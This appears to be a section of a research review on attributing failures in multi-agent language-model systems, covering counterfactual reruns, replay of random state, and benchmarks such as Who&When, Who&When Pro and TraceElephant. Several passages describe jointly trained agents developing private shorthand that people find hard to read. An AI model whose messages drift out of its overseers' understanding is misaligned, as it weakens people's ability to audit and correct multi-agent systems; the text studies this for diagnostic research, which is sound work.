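Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) show in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* how easily developers can miss hidden state. They used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random 5% or 20% of the time. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored each saved state, and confirmed that the restored data were identical to the original.

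The restored runs still diverged from the live run in 9 of 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 of 24 at the higher one. A computer usually takes random numbers from a sequence determined by a starting value, the seed. The live run had already used part of the sequence, but the restored process started again at the beginning, so the tools failed at different points. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the sequence, all 24 restored runs matched the live run at both failure rates.

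Comparing copies restored from the same saved state would have missed the problem, because all five restarted from the same wrong position and so always agreed. Checking the final grade would have missed it too, because the script retried failed tools until they worked, so the grade never changed. The experiment doesn't show how much such a fault would affect a team of language models.

To support the claim that a particular run would have succeeded with a different plan, a developer has to rerun it with the same random outcomes after the plan as in the original. The claim that the team succeeds more often with that plan is about an average, which is what C3 estimates, so new random numbers are fine if each rerun draws them independently. If five reruns all restart the same random sequence, they repeat the same tool failures and give much less information than five independent runs.

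Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask researchers to restore a state, continue without changing anything, and report how often the result matches the live run. For claims about averages, they ask instead for evidence that restored and live runs give sufficiently similar results over many repetitions. They call this evidence a replay certificate and found none in the rerun methods they reviewed. Exact replay may be impossible with a model on someone else's server. When they sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, the responses differed in all four comparisons.

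Unchanged reruns also guard against mistaking luck for a cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible if at least one of several proposed corrections turns the failure into a success. If reruns succeed 30% of the time whatever the step contains, a harmless step with three proposed corrections would be blamed 66% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a safer rule that measures how resampling a step changes the whole distribution of outcomes, but validates it only on synthetic examples.

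A successful correction also doesn't show that the corrected step was the faulty one. Zhang used two automatic scores to choose a step in each of 30 failed runs and picked a promising alternative action there. With either score, this raised success by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action. But it beat doing the same at randomly chosen steps by only 3.3 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A capable agent can sometimes recover from several places in a run, including places where it had made no mistake.

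### Keeping the luck the same

In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) developed TWICE, a method for changing one decision in a run while keeping the randomness in later turns the same. A model can sample a token by adding a random number to each possible token's score and picking the token with the highest total. TWICE saves these random numbers during the original run and reuses them in the turns after the changed decision.

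Matching the luck between paired runs makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose one plan succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. With independent luck, the outcomes differ in half of all pairs, and the worse plan wins in 20% of all pairs. If the luck matched perfectly, the outcomes would differ in only 10% of pairs, and the better plan would win all of them.

Surio and colleagues tested TWICE on a single search agent with a fixed collection of documents. The share of credits with the wrong sign fell from 21.7% with independent randomness to 6.9% with TWICE. The method needs tools that return the same result for the same request, and access to the model's sampling program. It could in principle work for a team of agents, but Surio and colleagues didn't test this.

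### A message's value depends on its readers

Like the local rewards in Optimas, C3 measures how much a message helps the agents that currently read it. In the earlier table of invented planner and solver results, the trained solver succeeded 90% of the time with the trained planner's shorthand and 35% with ordinary prose. If C3 compares one message of each kind, the shorthand gets a credit of +55 points. With the untrained solver, the success rates are 30% and 40%, so the shorthand gets −10. Neither credit measures whether the plan describes a correct method.

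The shorthand is a private convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. It identifies conventions by recording the score of every pair of agents in a population. A developer could do the same with planners and solvers from several training runs. A planner that succeeds only with its own solver probably relies on a private convention. C3's reruns all use the current partners, so such a planner can earn full credit.

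A plainly worded message can also receive credit when the answer it proposes is wrong. In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which five agents each propose an answer and an integrator writes the final one. In one engineering problem, all five proposals were wrong. One of them contained a formula that gives the correct 7.00 mm, but its stated answer was 1.73 mm. The integrator was right in 13 of 40 runs with this proposal and in none of 20 without it. When the researchers removed a different wrong proposal instead, the integrator was right in 19 of 20 runs.

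The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, but they also ran a planned test of 73 wrong proposals that had seemed to help Google's Gemma model. In new runs, 34 of the 73 passed a test for helpfulness, when at most about 21 should have passed by chance. The evidence for OpenAI's gpt-oss model was much weaker. Yang and colleagues measured value by removing messages, but C3 would also give positive credit to a wrong proposal that helps more than the agent's usual ones. If the agent's role is to give a correct answer, an engineer should mark such a proposal as a failure despite its credit.

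Conventions that work between models may not work for people. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs play a communication game with pictures. Pairs of models and pairs of people both became more accurate while using shorter messages, but mixed pairs did not develop conventions in this way. Prompting the models to write more like people made their messages about as short as those in human pairs, but the mixed pairs remained less accurate. An engineer who reads a trained team's messages after a failure may have similar trouble understanding them, even if C3 has measured precisely how much each message helped.

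## Who&When: finding the responsible agent in a failed run

C3 requires a system that can be rerun, but a developer often has only the log of a failed run. The developer then asks another language model, the judge, to read the log and name the agent and the step at fault. Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, appeared in 2025. Judges have since become much better at the task, but their scores depend heavily on how researchers collected and labelled the failures.

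### 184 failed runs

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems. Magentic-One, a hand-built team with a coordinator and specialists such as a web surfer, produced 58 of the logs. The other 126 come from teams assembled by a program called CaptainAgent. The tasks are questions that require web searches, files and calculations. Experts read each log and agreed on which agent and step caused the failure, and why.

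The step they looked for is the decisive error, introduced earlier. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express it as a formula. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}$ be the run that results from correcting the action at step $i$ and letting everything after it unfold from there. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction leads to success:

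$$i^* = \min\{\, i : Z(\tilde{\tau}^{(i)}) = 0 \,\}.$$

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step $i^*$.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the benchmark in which the task was to count the films that two top-ten rankings had in common. A web-surfing agent retrieved a table at step 12. At step 16 an assistant compared the rankings but missed *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table, and the answer given at step 19 was five films instead of six. The table was correct and the final count followed from the comparison, so the decisive error is at step 16.

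The experts did not rerun the systems to check their labels. Each label is a judgement about what would have happened after a correction.

Who&When tests three ways of querying a judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive. In binary search, it picks the half of the log that contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. A 64-step log takes one call with the first method, up to 64 with the second and six with the third.

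In the first tests, the best scores were 53.5% for finding the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the step. Random guessing finds the right step in 4.2% of the Magentic-One runs and 19.1% of the CaptainAgent runs, according to Liao and colleagues. That averages about 14% over all 184 runs, so the early judges were no better than chance at finding the step.

### Better procedures and newer models

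With the open model GLM-5.2 as the judge, Deng and colleagues reached 72.3% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% in identifying the step. Their system first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and what they affected before asking for a verdict. Given the whole log at once, the same model scored 62.5% and 17.9%.

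The procedure therefore accounts for most of the progress in identifying the right step. Liao and colleagues used a similar procedure with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and found the right step in 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs and 50.0% of the CaptainAgent runs. However, their system also has rules for dividing responsibility, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the one that carried it out. Some of the gain may come from rules that match the annotators' habits.

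Judges that read the whole log at once were also often close when they missed the exact step. GLM-5.2 named the exact step in 17.9% of runs and was within one step in 46.7%. It may often have identified the error but miscounted the steps, and a miscount that small would matter little to a developer reading that part of the log.

Diagnoses can help with repairs even when they are imperfect. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a program that turns lessons from old runs into written instructions, and accuracy on new tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on failures labelled through reruns and planted errors, and its feedback improved existing agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. A diagnosis includes an explanation as well as a step number, so these gains do not show that the judges named the right step.

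### Errors planted on purpose

In July 2026, Liu, Xi and colleagues released *Who&When Pro*, a dataset of 12,326 failures made from successful runs. Their program replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps a run only if the injected error made it fail. The runs come from 15 agent frameworks and involve text, images and video. There are 18 kinds of error, including faulty perception and poor coordination.

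Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvo-RSI*, queried the same models on this benchmark and three other sets of failures, including TraceElephant, which keeps fuller records. The table shows how often each model named the right step:

| Model | Who&When, Magentic-One | Who&When, CaptainAgent | Who&When Pro | TraceElephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.1% | 11.1% | 72.4% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.3% | 22.2% | 70.4% | 32.0% |
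| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 12.1% | 18.3% | 61.8% | 23.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 59.8% | 27.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 11.1% | 52.7% | 26.0% |

Every model found the faulty step far more often when the error had been planted. But the models named the right agent in 40% to 65% of the Who&When Pro runs, no more often than on Who&When. These agent scores are lower than the step scores, which is odd because the step determines the agent. They may partly reflect how the test matches names. Using a more elaborate procedure, Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs and the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs they scored for agents. Neither paper tested the strongest closed models, which might do better.

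Injecting errors makes the labels more certain. Who&When Pro observes that a run succeeds without the error and fails with it, whereas a Who&When label depends on an expert's opinion about a run that never took place.

This still doesn't prove that the error caused the failure, because a resumed run can also fail by chance. If a system succeeds 80% of the time from the chosen step, a harmless injection would be followed by failure one time in five, and a filter that keeps only failures would keep those cases. Rerunning from the same step without the injected error would show how often runs fail by chance.

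### Traces of the injection

Planted errors can also be easy to find for the wrong reason, such as their wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two Who&When Pro text systems that record the agent's reasoning. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step separately, using only its words. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household chores, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents.

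Finding a mistake should require comparing steps. In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed, and only an earlier step shows that it has not found the book. But the classifier relied most on common words such as "already", "so" and "now". Xu and Gao could not tell whether the planted mistakes were simply obvious or the program that injected them had left traces in the wording.

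The program that injects errors left a clear trace in ALFAgent. It adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then resumes the run, but the resumed steps in ALFAgent contain no written reasoning. The planted error was therefore the last step with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. Two small models fine-tuned on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, had scored 58.8% and 57.2% and lost at most 9 points. A judge trained on planted errors may therefore learn to detect traces of the injection instead of the errors themselves. Before testing judges, *BLADE* (2026) removed metadata that revealed where errors were injected, but this would not remove traces in the agents' own words.

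Planted errors probably don't fully explain the gap in scores between Who&When and Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao also studied AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 planted and 55 natural failures. A classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones, so natural errors were not harder for it. The planted and natural failures also differ in task type, because every coding failure in AFTraj was planted. Disputed labels and incomplete logs may explain part of the low scores on Who&When.

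The main shortcoming of planted errors is that they are tidier than real failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 95 published failures of agent teams, using AI tools to help annotate them. Faults often entered before the step that human annotators labeled decisive. In most runs, the log already contained evidence that would have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. A judge trained on runs with one error planted in an otherwise successful sequence gets little practice with such cases.

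### What the agents had read

Who&When logs record what agents wrote but not what they received. If a solver uses the wrong number, its output can look the same whether it ignored the right number or never received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen et al., April 2026), which introduced TraceElephant, estimates that developers can't reliably assign blame in at least 21% of the Who&When cases.

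TraceElephant contains 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-Agent. Each record includes the prompts and messages that an agent received, the tool results and a description of the system, along with a copy of the system that can run again. Chen and colleagues gave a judge the correct answer to each task, let it search the record, and then removed parts of the record:

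| Record available to the judge | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The fuller record nearly doubled the judge's accuracy in identifying the step responsible for the failure, but helped less in identifying the agent. Inputs mattered most for the step, presumably because they show whether an agent introduced an error or passed one on. When the judge wasn't given the correct answer to the task, its accuracy fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

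When the judge could also correct a suspected step and rerun the system, its step accuracy rose slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. A rerun can rule out a suspected step, but the judge still has to choose the right step to test.

### Several defensible answers

A judge can also lose points for giving a reasonable answer that differs from the label. MP-Bench, which In and colleagues released in March 2026, is designed to allow for this. It has 289 logs from 121 systems. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why and described what the agent should have done. The benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, so a developer can start with those that all three marked.

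When In and colleagues queried models several times, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. They conclude that models seemed poor at finding errors because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. That can be only part of the explanation. Allowing several guesses and accepting several answers raises the chance of a match even if the judge is no better. And Deng and colleagues raised step accuracy from 17.9% to 52.7% with the same model and labels, so many of the earlier answers must have missed labels that the model was able to match.

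How much experts disagree may depend on their instructions. MP-Bench's annotators received no guidance about what a correct run looks like. TraceElephant's annotators had full records and a written rule that takes the agents' roles into account. Their first, independent labels agreed at 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MP-Bench reports disagreement differently, so the two results can't be compared directly.

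Another approach is to label every step that contributed to the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) does this with rules for common cases. For example, if an agent repeats a failed search, the first attempt counts as reasonable exploration and each repeat is labeled as contributing.

Lists of faulty agents need careful scoring. In the Aegis benchmark, a model must name every faulty agent in a conversation. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on F1, which gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 20.7% of conversations, compared with 1.5% for blaming every agent.

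### Two errors in one run

Even with a perfect record and unlimited reruns, the definition of a decisive error can fail to give an answer. Suppose an office orders 20 lamps at €30 each, plus €50 for delivery, so the correct total is €650. A search agent reports the price of a different lamp, €33, and a calculating agent leaves out the delivery charge.

| Correction | Total |
|---|---|
| None | €660 |
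| Price only | €600 |
| Delivery only | €710 |
| Both | €650 |

Each of the two errors is enough to make the answer wrong, so correcting only one would not fix it, and the run has no decisive error. An annotator who must name one step has to use some other rule, such as choosing the earlier or larger error. It would be more accurate to report the smallest set of corrections that would have worked, which here contains both.

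Now suppose the calculating agent includes delivery, but a checker meant to compare the price with the shop's website approves the €33. Correcting either the price or the checker's verdict leads to the right total. Under the definition, blame falls on the earliest such step, which is the search agent's.

Chen and colleagues blame the step after which the run can no longer recover, which changes both verdicts. In the run with two calculation errors, no agent was going to check the price, so the blame falls on the search agent, whose report made failure inevitable. In the other run, the blame moves to the checker. A judge trained on one benchmark could therefore lose points on another that uses a different rule.

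Sometimes both agents need correcting although the log contains only one error. Suppose the search agent finds no price and the run stops before the calculating agent acts. If a developer supplies the price and continues the run, the calculating agent may then leave out the delivery charge. In that case, the only mistake in the log fails the test for a decisive error, because correcting it doesn't make the run succeed.

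The same correction can also work in some reruns and fail in others. If the calculating agent omits the delivery charge in 60% of reruns, correcting the price makes only the other 40% succeed. The definition counts a correction as either successful or not, so a developer has to choose a threshold for the success rate or report the percentage.

### A correct message that the solver cannot use

Joint training adds a problem that more reruns can't solve. In the pens example, the right answer was nine packs of 12. Suppose a planner and a solver trained together have developed a private shorthand in which `100:12 t` makes the solver round up and `100:12 k` makes it round to the nearest whole number. The planner writes `100:12 k` and the solver outputs 8. A reader who knows the shorthand would blame the planner, because its message specified the wrong kind of rounding and the solver followed it.

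To test this, an investigator replaces the planner's message with a correct one in plain English. But the solver has adapted to the shorthand and handles ordinary prose badly:

| Message to the solver | Answer | Verdict on the planner |
|---|---|---|
| `100:12 k` (original) | 8 | – |
| "Divide 100 by 12 and round up." | 8.33 | Cleared |
| `100:12 t` | 9 | Blamed |

If the investigator corrects the planner's message in English, the run still fails, so the message does not count as the decisive error. Replacing the solver's output with 9 makes the run succeed, so the solver's output counts as the decisive error instead. If the investigator writes the correction in shorthand, the planner's message is the decisive error. The definition does not specify the language of the correction, so for a co-adapted pair the result depends on which one the investigator chooses.

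To check for this problem, the investigator can take runs that succeeded, translate the planner's messages faithfully into English and run the solver again. If the solver succeeds only 35% of the time with ordinary prose, as in the earlier invented table, a single rerun with a correct English plan would wrongly clear a faulty planner 65% of the time. Failure after an English correction would then be weak evidence that the planner was not at fault.

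Rerunning the pipeline many times helps somewhat. If the original message always fails and the English correction succeeds 35% of the time, the planner's message clearly contributed to the failure. The investigator can also sample other messages from the planner, as C3 does, and may find one that works, such as `100:12 t`, which shows that a different message would have changed the result. But the investigator still needs to know what the symbols mean to say that the planner did its job wrong.

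A correction can also contain too much information. If the investigator replaces the plan with "The answer is 9", the solver may copy it. The run then succeeds even if the original plan was sound and the solver had made an arithmetic error, so the investigator blames the planner for the solver's mistake. A fair replacement does only the planner's job, so the investigator needs to define that job.

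We do not know how often trained language models develop such shorthand. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which agents trained to cooperate developed messages that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. Unlike language models, many of these agents began without a shared language.

### No test on jointly trained teams

A literature search, which was not exhaustive, found no published failure-attribution benchmark that contains jointly trained pipelines and no study that measures attribution accuracy before and after joint training. The teams in Who&When, MP-Bench and TraceElephant coordinate existing models through prompts. So do Magentic-One, MetaGPT and the debating team DyLAN, which are among the 15 frameworks in Who&When Pro. Other researchers' descriptions of that benchmark don't list all its frameworks, so there may be an exception. Su and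 colleagues train a model together with the software that runs it, but that model is the judge, not part of the system being diagnosed.

The accuracy figures therefore come from teams whose agents had not been trained to adapt to one another. Judges might be less accurate on a jointly trained team if its messages had drifted from their usual meanings, or more accurate if training had made each agent's work more consistent.

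A fair test of this would plant the same error at the same step in the team before and after training, and give the judge full records of both runs. Comparing the team's natural failures would not settle the question, because training removes the easier failures and leaves harder ones. In the trained version, the planted error would have to be in the team's own shorthand, such as a `k` in place of a `t`. An English instruction to make a mistake could make the planner drop its shorthand, and the judge could then find the planted step by its unusual wording, as the classifier may have done in the ALFAgent runs.
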